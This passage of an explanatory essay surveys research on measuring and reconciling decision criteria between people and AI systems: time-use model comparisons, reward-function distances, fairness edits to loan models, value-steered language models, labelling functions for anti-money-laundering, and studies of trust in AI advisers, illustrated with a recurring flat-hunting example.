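In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring shared criteria directly by fitting the same decision model to people's choices and to language models' choices, then comparing the two sets of parameters.

The researchers used data on 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey, which records how respondents spent one day. On average, people spent 247 minutes working, 266 on leisure, 578 on sleep and personal care, and 349 on everything else. They described each respondent to five language models, which divided the 1,440 minutes of a day among the same four activities. All five models now have successors.

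The decision model assumes that people get the most they can from the sum of

(weight of the activity) × ln(minutes spent on it)

over the four activities. The logarithm means that each extra minute adds less than the one before. The weight of an activity depends on the person's age, sex, education, earnings, race and whether they live with a partner. With a fixed number of minutes, the best share of the day for an activity is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. The researchers fitted the effect of each trait on each activity, once for the people and once for each language model, taking "everything else" as the baseline.

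Claude 3.7 came closest to the people, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 for work. Qwen 2.5 had negative similarities for all three activities. The researchers also calculated the mean deviation, the average distance between a model's coefficients and the human ones. The right-hand column of the table shows the mean deviation recalculated from their published coefficients without two very small groups.

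| Model | Mean deviation | Without Native Americans and Pacific Islanders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.189 | 0.095 |

The ranking of the models depends heavily on these two groups, which included only about 40 of the 4,307 people, with one day of data for each. Qi and colleagues left the groups out of their main charts because the estimates were unstable, but kept them in the averages, where they account for 42% of the total deviation. Without these groups, Qwen moves from last place to third, and its similarity for work changes from −0.24 to 0.54.

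Among the larger groups, the gaps were biggest for Black respondents and married people. Living with a spouse lowered the coefficient for work by 0.236 for people but raised it by 0.046 for GPT-4o. Part of this may be because the survey recorded a particular day, on which at least a quarter of respondents did no work, while the prompt asked for a typical day that would maximize happiness. The printed prompt doesn't mention marital status, but the actual prompt probably did, because GPT-4o's timetables differed clearly between married and single people.

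The researchers tested whether the coefficients were stable by making small changes to the data, such as raising the earnings of the lower-paid half or increasing the share of Asian respondents by two percentage points, and fitting the models again. The change in racial mix moved the XChoice coefficients by 15% of their overall size and those of an ordinary regression by 75%. The change in earnings moved them by 2.5% and 4.3%, so the XChoice estimates don't depend much on the exact mix of respondents. But raising someone's recorded earnings doesn't change how they spent their day, so the test can't show whether people's priorities would stay the same if they really earned more.

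Finally, they tried to narrow the largest gaps by giving GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 findings from research on time use. For married people, GPT-4o's similarity to the human coefficients rose from 0.28 to 0.74, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.70 to −0.02. For Black respondents, both models' similarities rose slightly but stayed strongly negative, at −0.78 and −0.67. The findings were sometimes a poor match for the respondent. For a 53-year-old Black man with an advanced degree, the system retrieved three findings about urban African American teenagers, including how much television they watched. Each similarity is also calculated from only three coefficients, one per activity, so a small change in one of them can change the result substantially.

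Better data and prompts could solve most of these problems, but the main one would remain. The coefficients show how time use differs between groups, not what criteria any person uses. A married person doesn't give "being married" a weight when deciding how long to sleep. Similarly, a survey might find that tenants over 50 rent larger flats, but we couldn't infer from this how much extra rent any one of them would pay for another square metre. XChoice also assigns the same weights to any two people with the same traits, even if they care about different things.

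The decision model adds less than it seems to, because an activity's share of the day equals its share of the total weight. Somebody who works six hours a day must have a weight of 0.25 on work. Every timetable fits some set of weights perfectly, so no single timetable could show that the person follows a different rule. The formula can't be exactly the one the researchers fitted, since setting the baseline coefficients to zero, as they describe, would leave no time for "everything else". To learn how a person trades sleep against leisure, researchers would need several of that person's choices under different constraints, such as before and after a move that lengthened their commute.

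XChoice is still useful for checking whether language models can stand in for survey respondents. The models tended to produce similar timetables for everyone, with round numbers and too little time for other activities. These results show how well the models imitate a population, but they are little evidence of whether a model shares a particular person's priorities.

### Distances between reward functions

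A similar measurement problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function sets the reward for each step the system can take. Developers often estimate this function from people's choices, and then need to know how far the estimate is from what people want.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example much like the one about the flats. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then it goes to C, the user's last choice.

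Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), disregards differences that can't change which course of action is best. Doubling every reward makes no difference, and neither does adding the same amount to each. EPIC also disregards "potential shaping", in which a system earns a bonus for reaching a certain stage and loses it again on leaving. After removing these differences, EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a chosen set of steps. The distance is

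√((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposite ones.

A single choice of flat has no later stages, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the two judges' total scores. Over the four flats, the correlation is 0.55, which gives a distance of 0.47. Over flats that vary independently and equally on each criterion, the correlation is 0.92 and the distance is 0.20. Gleave and colleagues recommend measuring the distance over a broad range of plausible situations. They prove that a small distance limits how much the user can lose, as long as that range covers the situations that arise.

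*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that this guarantee is too weak because it doesn't limit the loss relative to what is at stake. It defines a family of distances that are zero only when two reward functions rank every policy, or plan of action, in the same order. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one means that a large loss is possible. Across 49,152 comparisons in small simulated environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

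For the flats, the worst-case loss is 560 euros a month, the most the person could lose by following the AI system's advice on any two flats within the ranges. It occurs when one flat costs 800 euros, is 10 minutes from work and has 30 square metres, while the other costs 1,200 euros, is 60 minutes away and has 80 square metres. The system gives the two the same score, so it might recommend either, but the person prefers the small, central flat by 560 euros a month.

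These distances are harder to apply to a real person because both require a complete reward function for each side, and nobody can supply one for a person. An analyst has to estimate it from the person's answers, and any error in the estimate carries over to the distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that an exact EPIC calculation has to cover every possible step, which is feasible only in small environments. STARC also requires knowing or simulating where each action leads. For a search that lasts weeks, that would include the chance that a better flat appears after the person turns one down.

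Estimated distances can also be badly wrong in absolute terms. When Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances by sampling in a simulated robot arm, they got 0.9 for two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance was 0. They got 1.4 for a random reward function and 1.7 for an opposite one. The estimates were in the right order, but someone who saw only the 0.9 would have wrongly concluded that the two equivalent functions seriously disagreed.

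In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), the person ranks some or all of a set of outcomes, and tau-b compares that ranking with the one the system's reward function produces. This avoids estimating the person's reward function, which makes it more practical for the flat hunter, but the result again depends on which items are ranked. For a one-off choice, the most useful idea from this research is to measure disagreement by how much worse off it would leave the person.

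### Whether there is anything stable to measure

One objection to every measure is that people are inconsistent. In the life-story experiment, people's choices correlated with their own earlier choices at only 0.49. If a person's answers vary that much, a low score for the AI system may reflect the person's inconsistency more than the system's performance.

A person's rate of agreement with themselves is the usual ceiling for an AI system's agreement with them, but it can be too low, because a consistent system can match an inconsistent person's answers more often than the person repeats them. With a consistency setting (*k*) of 20 in the logistic choice model, the flat hunter would repeat 68% of their answers on average if asked twice about all six pairs of flats. The AI system, which always gives the same answers, would match 65% of theirs, so it seems close to the limit. But a consistent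 system with exactly the person's weights would match 78%.

Analysts can roughly correct an observed correlation between two judges by dividing it by the square root of the product of their retest correlations. In the life-story experiment, this raises the correlation between GPT-5.4's immediate choices and people's from 0.33 to about 0.52, and the correlation between two people's choices from 0.22 to about 0.45. The model's correlation with people is then about 15% higher than the correlation between two people, down from 50% higher before the correction.

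It also helps to measure how closely people agree with one another. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, found that models agreed less with labour groups than with other groups. It notes that perhaps no one agrees with labour groups, and that the right test is to score agreement between humans in the same way. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports agreement both among experts and between experts and an AI judge for judgments of neutrality. Experts agreed with one another at 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.83. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, but on a different scale (F1), so the two figures don't show that it did better than an individual expert.

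A second difficulty is that many sets of weights fit the same choices. The flat hunter's ranking of D, B, A, C fits weights whose cosine similarity to the AI system's is anywhere from 0.73 to 0.98. The analyst should therefore report the whole range rather than a single number. Sometimes the range is enough to draw a conclusion. With straight-line value functions, for example, the same ranking put every possible rate for a square metre below the system's.

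The choice of alternatives can also change the result, as it did when the EPIC distance fell from 0.47 to 0.20. No sample is neutral, because a tenant searching in the centre faces different trade-offs from one searching in the suburbs, but the analyst can say which flats the result applies to. A test on typical listings measures how often the two judges will disagree in practice. To measure how different their criteria are, the analyst can use deliberately difficult pairs.

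Agreement is hardest to measure when a decision is ill-defined, because the person has no settled criteria to compare with the AI's. A measurement can still show how far the AI's criteria were from the person's on a given date. If the flat hunter is still deciding how much quiet matters, the analyst can offer pairs of equally quiet flats and compare how the person and the AI trade off rent, commute and area. This works only if those trade-offs don't depend on the noise. Once the person decides how much quiet matters, the analyst can measure again and keep both results.

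In other cases a settled reference exists but nobody should copy it. The bank in Weller and Barkett's study gave clear weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status, about as much as to housing and length of employment. The models relied less on those three traits, which lowered their similarity to the bank. A higher score would have meant, in part, a more discriminatory model. The measure can still show an auditor what each side responds to, but someone has to decide whether the reference is worth matching before treating a high score as good.

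### A protocol for comparing criteria

An analyst can deal with most of these problems by planning the measurement in advance:

1. Record the date, the criteria, how both judges measure them, their ranges, and the kind of flats the result is meant for.
2. Estimate both judges' trade-off rates from one set of choices, then prepare new pairs for testing that played no part in the estimates.
3. Make half of the new pairs typical of the listings and the other half conflict cases, in which the estimated rates predict that the person and the system will choose differently.
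4. Ask the person about the new pairs, and repeat them about a week later in a different order. Give the system the same pairs in both orders and in several wordings.
5. Report agreement on typical pairs and on conflict cases separately, next to the score that a system with the person's own estimated criteria would reach.
6. Give an interval for each result. A common way is to draw a new sample from the recorded choices at random, with repeats allowed, then recalculate everything, and do this 1,000 times.

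A good conflict case has a large difference between the options. Suppose two flats are equally far from work, and one has 30 more square metres but costs 336 euros more. The extra space is worth 192 euros to the person and 480 to the AI system. With a *k* of 20, the person would choose the cheaper flat 86% of the time. If they had the system's weights and were just as consistent, they would choose it only 19% of the time. A pair that differed by 10 square metres and 112 euros would also be a conflict case, but the person's choice would be close to chance, so the analyst would learn less from it.

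The intervals will often be wide. If the person and the system agree on 16 of 20 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. A hospital or bank that makes the same kind of decision every day can collect enough cases to narrow the interval. Someone renting one flat will have too few cases for that, and would do better to test only the trade-off that matters most to their choice.

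If the analysis puts the person's rate for a square metre between 5 and 8 euros and the system's between 14 and 18, the two disagree about space. If their rates for a minute of commuting are 7 to 12 euros and 7 to 9 euros, the analyst has found no difference over the commute but hasn't shown that the two agree. To show that, the analyst has to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, such as 2 euros a minute, and then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit.

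## Reconciling the criteria when they differ

With flat D gone, the AI system recommends C while the flat hunter prefers B. The main reason is that an extra square metre is worth 16 euros a month by the system's criteria and 6.40 euros by the person's. There are four ways to deal with this difference:

- The AI system adopts the person's criteria. The person will pay the rent and live in the flat, so their criteria should decide.
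- The person revises their criteria. This makes sense if the comparison reveals something they had overlooked.
- Both sides revise in turn. This suits ill-defined decisions, where there is no complete set of criteria to adopt yet.
- The difference stays because it carries information. A second opinion that always matches the first can't warn anybody of a mistake.

Averaging the two sets of weights would also end the disagreement, but C would then win even though nobody has given the flat hunter a reason to value space more.

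### Editing the AI system's weights

If the system is a scoring formula, an analyst can replace its weights with the person's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the same ranges and value functions, it will then recommend B. However, the system will also repeat the person's mistakes. If they ignored the range of rents when stating their weights, its recommendations would reflect that error.

Editing a trained predictor is harder because its attributes overlap. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, tested whether ordinary people could do it for loan decisions. They worked with 12 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan to design a prototype that displayed the decisions of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes and converts the total into a probability of approval. They had trained the model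 on 26 attributes of 700 real applications. Users could open an application, see each attribute's weight as a bar, and drag the bar to change the weight.

The model treated foreign applicants worse than citizens. Its disparate impact, the approval rate of foreigners divided by that of citizens, was 0.718, below the 0.8 that US law uses as a threshold for discrimination. The ratio in the original loan decisions was 0.854, so training had unintentionally widened the gap.

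In an online study, 388 people used the prototype for 20 minutes, and 230 of them changed weights, on about four applications each. The researchers applied the changes afterwards. Pooling everyone's changes raised the disparate impact ratio to 0.814, just above the threshold. But when the researchers applied each person's changes separately, the ratio rose for 115 people, to 0.91 on average, and fell for the other 115, to 0.63 on average.

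The two groups didn't differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ on credit risk, type of loan and joint mortgages. A person who wants to remove the influence of one criterion may therefore have to change several related ones. The participants also couldn't see the effect of their edits, because the prototype didn't update its decisions. A better tool would show which applicants gain or lose a loan after each change.

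The split doesn't prove that half the editors failed to express their own criteria. When asked how they had judged fairness, 26% of participants mentioned whether applicants could afford the loan, 16% equality of opportunity, and 15% treating similar individuals alike. Someone who cares most about affordability might lower the ratio and still bring the model closer to what they consider fair. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge that disparate impact may be the wrong measure and that future work should test the edits against the users' own criteria.

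### Describing a person's values to a language model

A user can steer a language model by describing the criteria it should follow. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy et al., 2025) presents an open-source system for comparing models steered this way. The user picks an attribute and a high or low target for it, and the system adds a matching description to the model's instructions.

One of the attributes is "moral desert", the view that people who behave well deserve more. In a medical triage example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a description of the attribute, the model treated the thief first. When its instructions told it to favour patients with moral merit, it treated the other person first and cited that merit as the reason.

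The researchers tested four open models on six triage attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol. They also tested whether a model could answer opinion surveys as someone from a given region, or with a given level of education or income, would. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the target.

| Model | Triage, no description | Triage, with description | Surveys, no description | Surveys, with description |
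|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 75.0 | 47.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 65.7 | 47.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.0 | 75.3 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6 | 74.1 | 58.6 | 58.8 |

The triage scores without a description are close to 50%, apparently because a model that ignores the target gives the same answer whether the target is high or low, and so is right half the time. Describing a value raised the scores by 16 to 26 percentage points. Describing a demographic group helped much less and sometimes lowered accuracy. For people earning at least $100,000, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 70.0% to 56.4%. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the results suggest that a flat hunter should tell a model what they care about rather than expect it to infer this from their age or income.

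Kaleido, a specialised model that estimates how relevant a value is to a choice and whether the choice supports it, did best on triage overall. Its two sizes scored 80.7% and 82.6% overall, but both scored only 50% on fairness.

Ravichandran and colleagues point out that ALIGN handles one preset attribute at a time and that they didn't link the results to any practical outcome, such as better care. The first limit matters most for the flat hunter, whose criteria are a trade-off between three things. The instruction "place a high emphasis on low rent" doesn't specify whether to pay 6.40 or 16 euros per square metre.

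### Three levels of risk tolerance

Descriptions work best for extreme preferences. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by comparing methods of choosing health insurance for three invented decision makers: Alex, who avoids all risk (a risk tolerance of 0), Brie, who is moderate (0.5), and Chad, who readily accepts risk (1). For each, a system had to pick one of four plans in 1,000 test cases.

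For each plan, the classical method finds similar choices among 5,000 training cases and uses them to estimate how much risk tolerance the plan implies. It then picks the plan whose estimate is closest to the target.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 received a written description of each person and no training cases. To choose for Brie, the model answered five times with Brie's description and five times with Alex's or Chad's. Each answer with Brie's description added a vote to the plan it picked, and each of the other answers subtracted one. The final choice was the plan with the highest total.

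| Method | Share of choices that matched the target |
|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.892 |
| GPT-5 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4 | 0.892 |

GPT-5 leads overall by nine decisions out of 3,000. But the language models were almost always right for Alex and Chad, the two extremes, and did worse for Brie, in the middle, where the classical method did better. Since GPT-5 scored nearly perfectly at both extremes, its average implies that it was right for Brie only about 70% of the time.

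Mainali and colleagues suggest that it is hard to describe a moderate attitude without borrowing words from the extremes. The voting rule may also contribute. Suppose three answers for Brie favour plan X and two favour plan Y, and three of the subtracted answers also favour X. Subtraction leaves X with no votes and Y with two, so Y wins even though most of the answers for Brie favoured X. A moderate person often shares a choice with one of the extremes, and this rule penalises such choices.

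The test may also have favoured the classical method. The original dataset had only four levels of risk tolerance (0.01, 0.34, 0.67 and 1). The researchers trained a neural network to fill in the values between them, so the "correct" answers for Brie are that network's estimates. The classical method learned from cases labelled by the same network, while the language models had to guess what that network would label as moderate.

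No real person chose a plan in this comparison, so it measures how well each method reproduces a defined target. The classical method accepts a precise number such as 0.3, which has to be put into words for a language model. In practice, if a person's criteria are already numerical, it is safer to score the plans with a formula and use the language model for conversation.

### Showing people their own weights

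A person needs to see their criteria before they can revise them. Cognitive feedback shows people the weights inferred from their judgments, how consistently they apply those weights, and often the same information about someone else. Outcome feedback shows only whether a judgment was right, so someone who was wrong can't tell whether they used the wrong weights or applied the right ones carelessly.

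Dhami and Olsson trace research on such disagreements to Hammond's 1965 theory of interpersonal conflict, which explains how two people can disagree simply because of how each of them judges. If that is the cause, bargaining is a poor remedy, because neither side knows exactly what they disagree about.

In an early test, reported in *An Alternate Approach to Labor-Management Relations*, Balke, Hammond and Meyer (1973) asked negotiators who had settled a strike at a chemical company to re-enact the talks. The two sides understood each other's priorities poorly, even after long negotiations. Displaying both sides' weights helped to correct this, although the study was too small to show how often that leads to agreement.

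The larger body of experiments concerns accuracy. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) reviewed these experiments in *Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance*. They distinguished information about the task, such as how strongly each cue predicts the outcome, from information about how the person weights the cues. Information about the task improved people's judgments, but information about their own weights did little by itself.

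This finding limits how much feedback can help the flat hunter. No outcome reveals the true weight of floor area, so the kind of information that was most useful in these experiments isn't available. The AI system's weights can't replace it, because they show only how the system evaluates flats. A person who shifts their own weights towards the system's merely because they appear on the screen hasn't learned anything about flats.

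Feedback can still help a person check their criteria. C costs 300 euros more than B, and the flat hunter values its shorter commute at 48 euros. The 25 extra square metres would have to be worth the other 252 euros, or 10.08 euros each. The flat hunter can ask whether they would pay 252 euros for a room to work in. If they have just agreed with their employer to work from home three days a week, the answer may be yes, and the commute will matter less too. They would then have a reason for revising their criteria that they could explain to someone else.

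### The Denver police bullet

Some disagreements that look like conflicts over values are partly about facts. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard handgun bullet with a hollow-point one, which they expected to stop suspects more effectively. Civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought ballistics experts to public hearings, where people argued about which bullet to choose without separating what a bullet does from what the police should want it to do.

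Hammond and Adelman (1976), in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment*, describe how researchers divided the question:

1. City officials and others with an interest in the decision judged hypothetical bullets described by three criteria: stopping effectiveness, severity of injury and threat to bystanders. The researchers inferred each person's weights from these judgments.
2. Experts in firearms, ballistics and wounds rated 80 real bullets on the same three criteria. They didn't say which bullet the police should use.
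3. The researchers combined the experts' ratings with weights for the three criteria. Because people's weights differed widely, they gave all three criteria equal weight.

This procedure identified a bullet that stopped suspects more effectively than the standard one, caused less injury, and posed less threat to bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had proposed. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

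The dispute ended without anyone having to adopt another person's weights. The ratings showed that some bullets could stop suspects better without injuring them more, which many people had assumed was impossible. Since the chosen bullet was better than the standard one on all three criteria, any set of weights would have favoured the change. The choice among the other 79 bullets depended on the weights, and giving the criteria equal weight was also a value judgment, although it may have looked neutral.

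Technical research alone could not have settled the matter. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a US government report from the same period, compared cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people. Experts can provide such measurements, but the measurements can't show how much extra danger to bystanders a city should accept for a more effective bullet.

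The flat hunter can divide their own disagreement with the AI system in the same way. The system may have better data on whether the journey from B takes 20 minutes at eight in the morning, which is a factual question, but the person should decide what a minute is worth. One successful case doesn't show that this method works generally, and the method will help less when no alternative is good enough on every criterion.

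### Revising in turn with labelling functions

Cognitive feedback assumes that a judge already has weights to show. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara designed the DARE framework for ill-defined decisions. The name stands for deliberation, agency, resilience and empathy, the four principles they want decision-support systems to follow. In their main example, the bank analyst looking for money laundering must decide which customers to report. The process goes as follows:

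1. The analyst writes provisional criteria as rules, such as "flag repeated small transfers within three days".
2. The system turns each rule into one or more labelling functions, small programs that vote on whether a case is suspicious. A function can abstain on cases its rule doesn't cover.
3. A "label model" estimates how reliable each function is and combines the votes into a probability for each case.
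4. A second model learns from those probabilities and applies the pattern to new cases, including some that no rule covers.
5. A display shows the analyst where rules contradict one another and where none of them applies. The system also groups related rules into named concepts.
6. The analyst edits, merges or deletes rules, and accepts or rejects new ones that the system suggests. The cycle then starts again.

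The third step may seem impossible, since nobody has told the system which cases are truly suspicious. The trick is to use the agreement between functions. Suppose three functions vote on every account. The first and second agree on 74% of accounts, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 65%. For two functions with accuracies *p* and *q* that make their mistakes independently, the rate of agreement is

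*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Three rates of agreement are enough to solve for three accuracies. If each function is better than chance and equally accurate on suspicious and innocent accounts, the answers are 90%, 80% and 75%.

The accuracies then determine how much each vote counts. Suppose the first function calls an account suspicious and the other two disagree. If half of all the accounts are suspicious, the probability for this one is

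(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.43.

The two weaker functions together narrowly outweigh the best one. Because the figure is so close to 0.5, the analyst should review the account and the rules that disagree about it.

This calculation fails if the functions share a mistake. Three rules based on the same outdated idea of how criminals behave will often agree, and the label model will rate them as accurate. Real label models can allow for some overlap between functions, but they can't detect an error that all the rules share. A system that suggests variations on the analyst's own rules could make this worse, because the new votes would look like independent support.

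Grouping rules into concepts can lead the analyst to a better criterion. For example, rules about repeated small transfers and about amounts just below a reporting limit may form a concept that Chatzimparmpas and Dimara call "fund structuring", in which someone splits a large sum to avoid attention. The analyst may then rewrite a rule about transfer size to look for regular timing instead.

The system can suggest a rule, but the analyst decides whether to adopt it as a criterion. This suits a decision the analyst has to answer for. It also makes DARE more like a careful way of giving an AI system the analyst's criteria than a negotiation between two independent judges. If the system already had strong criteria of its own, like the flat adviser, the analyst would still need to measure and compare them.

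### A first test on bank transactions

Chatzimparmpas and Dimara tried part of this process on a public dataset of about five million bank transactions, 0.1% of them labelled as money laundering. A decision maker began with one rule, to flag transactions that form a circular flow of funds, beginning and ending in the same account. GPT-4o turned the rule into a labelling function. The function flagged 1.92% of cases in a development subset containing 20% of the data.

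The language model then proposed related rules, such as flagging transactions above 50,000 euros that had the same sending and receiving currency. The decision maker reviewed and refined them. The researchers suggest such rules could then be grouped under concepts such as circular flows.

The function flagged about 19,200 transactions, or 1.92% of the subset. That figure doesn't measure how many of the flagged transactions were laundering. If the subset had the same share of laundering as the whole dataset, it contained about 1,000 laundering transactions, so even if the function had caught them all, only about one flag in 19 would have been correct. The dataset has labels, so the researchers could have measured how many the function caught, but they report no accuracy figure.

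This small feasibility exercise shows that current tools can turn a sentence into a working rule and suggest other rules. It had no user study, so it doesn't show whether analysts make better decisions with DARE or whether their criteria and the system's come closer together. The researchers call it preliminary and say the framework needs testing with decision makers and the people their decisions affect.

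Somewhat more evidence supports the part in which people refine their rules. The researchers describe a system by Lin and colleagues that helps users write labelling functions for detecting phishing emails and shows them where the functions conflict. One user began with the question "Does the text contain a request for social media engagement?" and changed it to ask whether the text tells the reader to follow someone on social media. The revised question is clearer, but phishing is a much better defined problem than money laundering.

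Chatzimparmpas and Dimara name several weaknesses of their framework. Language models can write faulty labelling functions, especially from complicated instructions, so short and simple rules work better. Some of what an experienced analyst knows, such as institutional memory or a sense that something is wrong, may not fit into any rule. Without known answers, the share of cases the rules cover and how often the rules conflict are only rough signs of quality. Getting started is also hard when there are few confirmed cases. People without technical training may find labelling functions too abstract. Users may also accept a flawed suggestion without noticing that it departs from what they meant.

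### Telling a useful difference from an error

When there is a right answer, full agreement between a person and an AI system makes their mistakes harder to detect. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each classify 80% of skin lesions correctly as benign or malignant, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68% of lesions, and 94% of those shared answers will be right. The other 32% deserve another look. If the system copied the doctor's criteria perfectly, the two would always agree and still be wrong about 20% of lesions, but there would be no disagreements to show which lesions to recheck. Real mistakes are rarely independent, so the benefit of comparing answers will be smaller, but it disappears only when both make the same mistakes.

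To find out whether a particular difference is useful, an analyst can start by checking the data. If the AI system has the wrong floor area for flat C, correcting the figure may resolve the disagreement over that flat. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara recommend that displays mark missing data differently from conflicting criteria, because collecting more information can fill a gap but won't settle a conflict over what matters.

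The analyst should then repeat the comparison to rule out inconsistency. If the difference persists, the analyst should look for the cause and ask whether the person would accept it as a reason. An adviser trained mostly on families may favour space for a reason that doesn't apply to someone living alone. An adviser that favours space because its past users found small flats hard to work in may be pointing out something the person forgot.

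Outcomes are the best test when they are available. The analyst can collect the cases in which the two judges disagreed and check who was right more often, and about what. A bank can do this with loans it made, although it won't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The flat hunter can't do this because they will never live in both B and C.

A persistent conflict can also show that one word covers two criteria. In the second example for DARE, city planners decide where to put shade trees and water sprays before a heatwave. Temperature readings and data on social vulnerability point to the same outer areas, but they conflict in central districts, where the heat is moderate and many residents are vulnerable. Both sources could be right. The planners had not decided whether "need" depended on heat or on residents' ability to cope with it, and averaging the two sources would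 have hidden that question.

When the person and the AI keep different criteria, the AI can explain how the difference affects its recommendation. The flat adviser could recommend B by the person's own criteria and add that C would be better if 25 more square metres were worth at least 252 euros a month to them. The person can then decide whether the extra space is worth that much.

### Decisions that affect several people

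The flat hunter can set their own weights because they bear most of the consequences. Suppose a friend moves in with them and values space and travel time exactly as the AI system does. C's advantages over B are worth 208 euros a month to the flat hunter and 440 to the friend. If they split C's extra 300 euros of rent equally and sharing doesn't change what the flat is worth to each of them, both are better off in C. The friend's preference counts because the friend will use the space and pay for it. The AI system has the same weights as the friend but no stake in the flat, so its weights count only as evidence for the flat hunter to consider.

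In other decisions, the people most affected have no say. A bank's customers don't write its rules on suspicious transactions, and loan applicants don't choose the weights that decide their applications. Nakao and colleagues argue that ordinary users should regain some influence over such systems but should not be the "sole arbiters" of fairness. Their results support this caution, since half the people who edited the model widened the gap between citizens and foreigners.

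A bank could also pass or fail the same test depending on whose edits it used. The researchers divided participants into overlapping groups according to cultural scores for their countries and pooled each group's edits. Every group's edits reduced the gap, but the ratios ranged from 0.792 to 0.888, so only some brought the model above the 0.8 threshold. The results are weak evidence about culture because the participants were mostly European and the scores describe countries rather than individuals.

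The Denver case suggests that relevant experts should establish the facts, including whom each alternative would affect and how, and that the people accountable for the decision should set the weights. They should do so after hearing from those affected, and publish the weights so that others can object. For an AI system used in loan or benefits decisions, this means neither the developer nor the individual official should quietly settle the trade-offs by adjusting a model.

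Even with this division, people may still disagree about the weights. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara would keep these disagreements visible and record who contributed each rule and why. A city that prioritizes the hottest streets could then show residents that some planners wanted to put isolated older people first, and reconsider its choice if those people fared badly in the heatwave.

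## Checking what the process does to people's reliance and criteria

If the flat adviser now uses the person's own trade-off rates, the person may start to check its advice less carefully, because the reasons it gives sound like their own. If it has kept its own rates, the person may come to value space more after weeks of reading its arguments, without deciding to. An analyst who aligns the criteria should therefore also check how much people rely on the system and whether their criteria have changed.

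### Shared values and trust

People seem to trust systems more when the systems share their values. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, report that agents rated as closer in values also scored higher on trust. But both measures are ratings, so a general liking for an agent could have raised both.

Willingness to work with a system can also grow without trust. In *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust*, Kural, Gebeşçe and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether one sentence follows from another, then showed them how their answers compared with those of the most similar model. People tended to want to collaborate with that model but didn't necessarily trust it to the same degree.

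Agreeing with one of an AI's decisions may not reassure people about its next one. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, from the University of Kent, reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total. Even people who agreed with an AI moral adviser's decision expected to disagree with the AI in future more than they would with a human adviser.

### Eight dilemmas and three advisers

Park and colleagues tested separately whether people want an adviser to share their decision or their reasons. They had 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom complete a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, the person could go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. For somebody who scored higher on caring for others than on achievement,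 the replies were:

- go to the party, because being there shows that you care (same decision, same reasons);
- go to the party, because it strengthens your reputation (same decision, different reasons);
- stay at home, because you can only sustain a friendship if you don't overextend yourself (opposite decision, same reasons).

Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They then chose advisers for new tasks, such as responding to a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and could refuse all three. The table gives percentages, and its first three columns cover only choices in which participants picked an adviser. The figures for consulting and acting are calculated from the published differences between advisers.

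| Role | Same decision and reasons | Same decision only | Same reasons only | Refused all advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma | 31 | 29 | 40 | not an option |
| Consult on a new task | 38 | 30 | 31 | 12 |
| Draft a message for review | 38 | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| Act on the person's behalf | 34 | 35 | 32 | 38 |

When choosing which adviser to ask, people most often picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest people may appreciate an alternative argued from their own values. In the later tasks, that adviser lost its lead, and none of the differences between the three advisers was statistically significant.

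The 40% could have a simpler explanation. Participants never said what they would do in each dilemma, so "opposite" means opposite to the option their questionnaire scores favoured. Suppose the questionnaire identified a person's preferred option 60% of the time, and people picked an adviser that recommended that option, whatever the reasons. Two advisers would then get 30% each and the third would get 40%, almost exactly what the study found. Adding a fourth adviser, with the opposite decision and different reasons, would help to test this. If only the decision mattered, the fourth adviser would take about half of the third's share.

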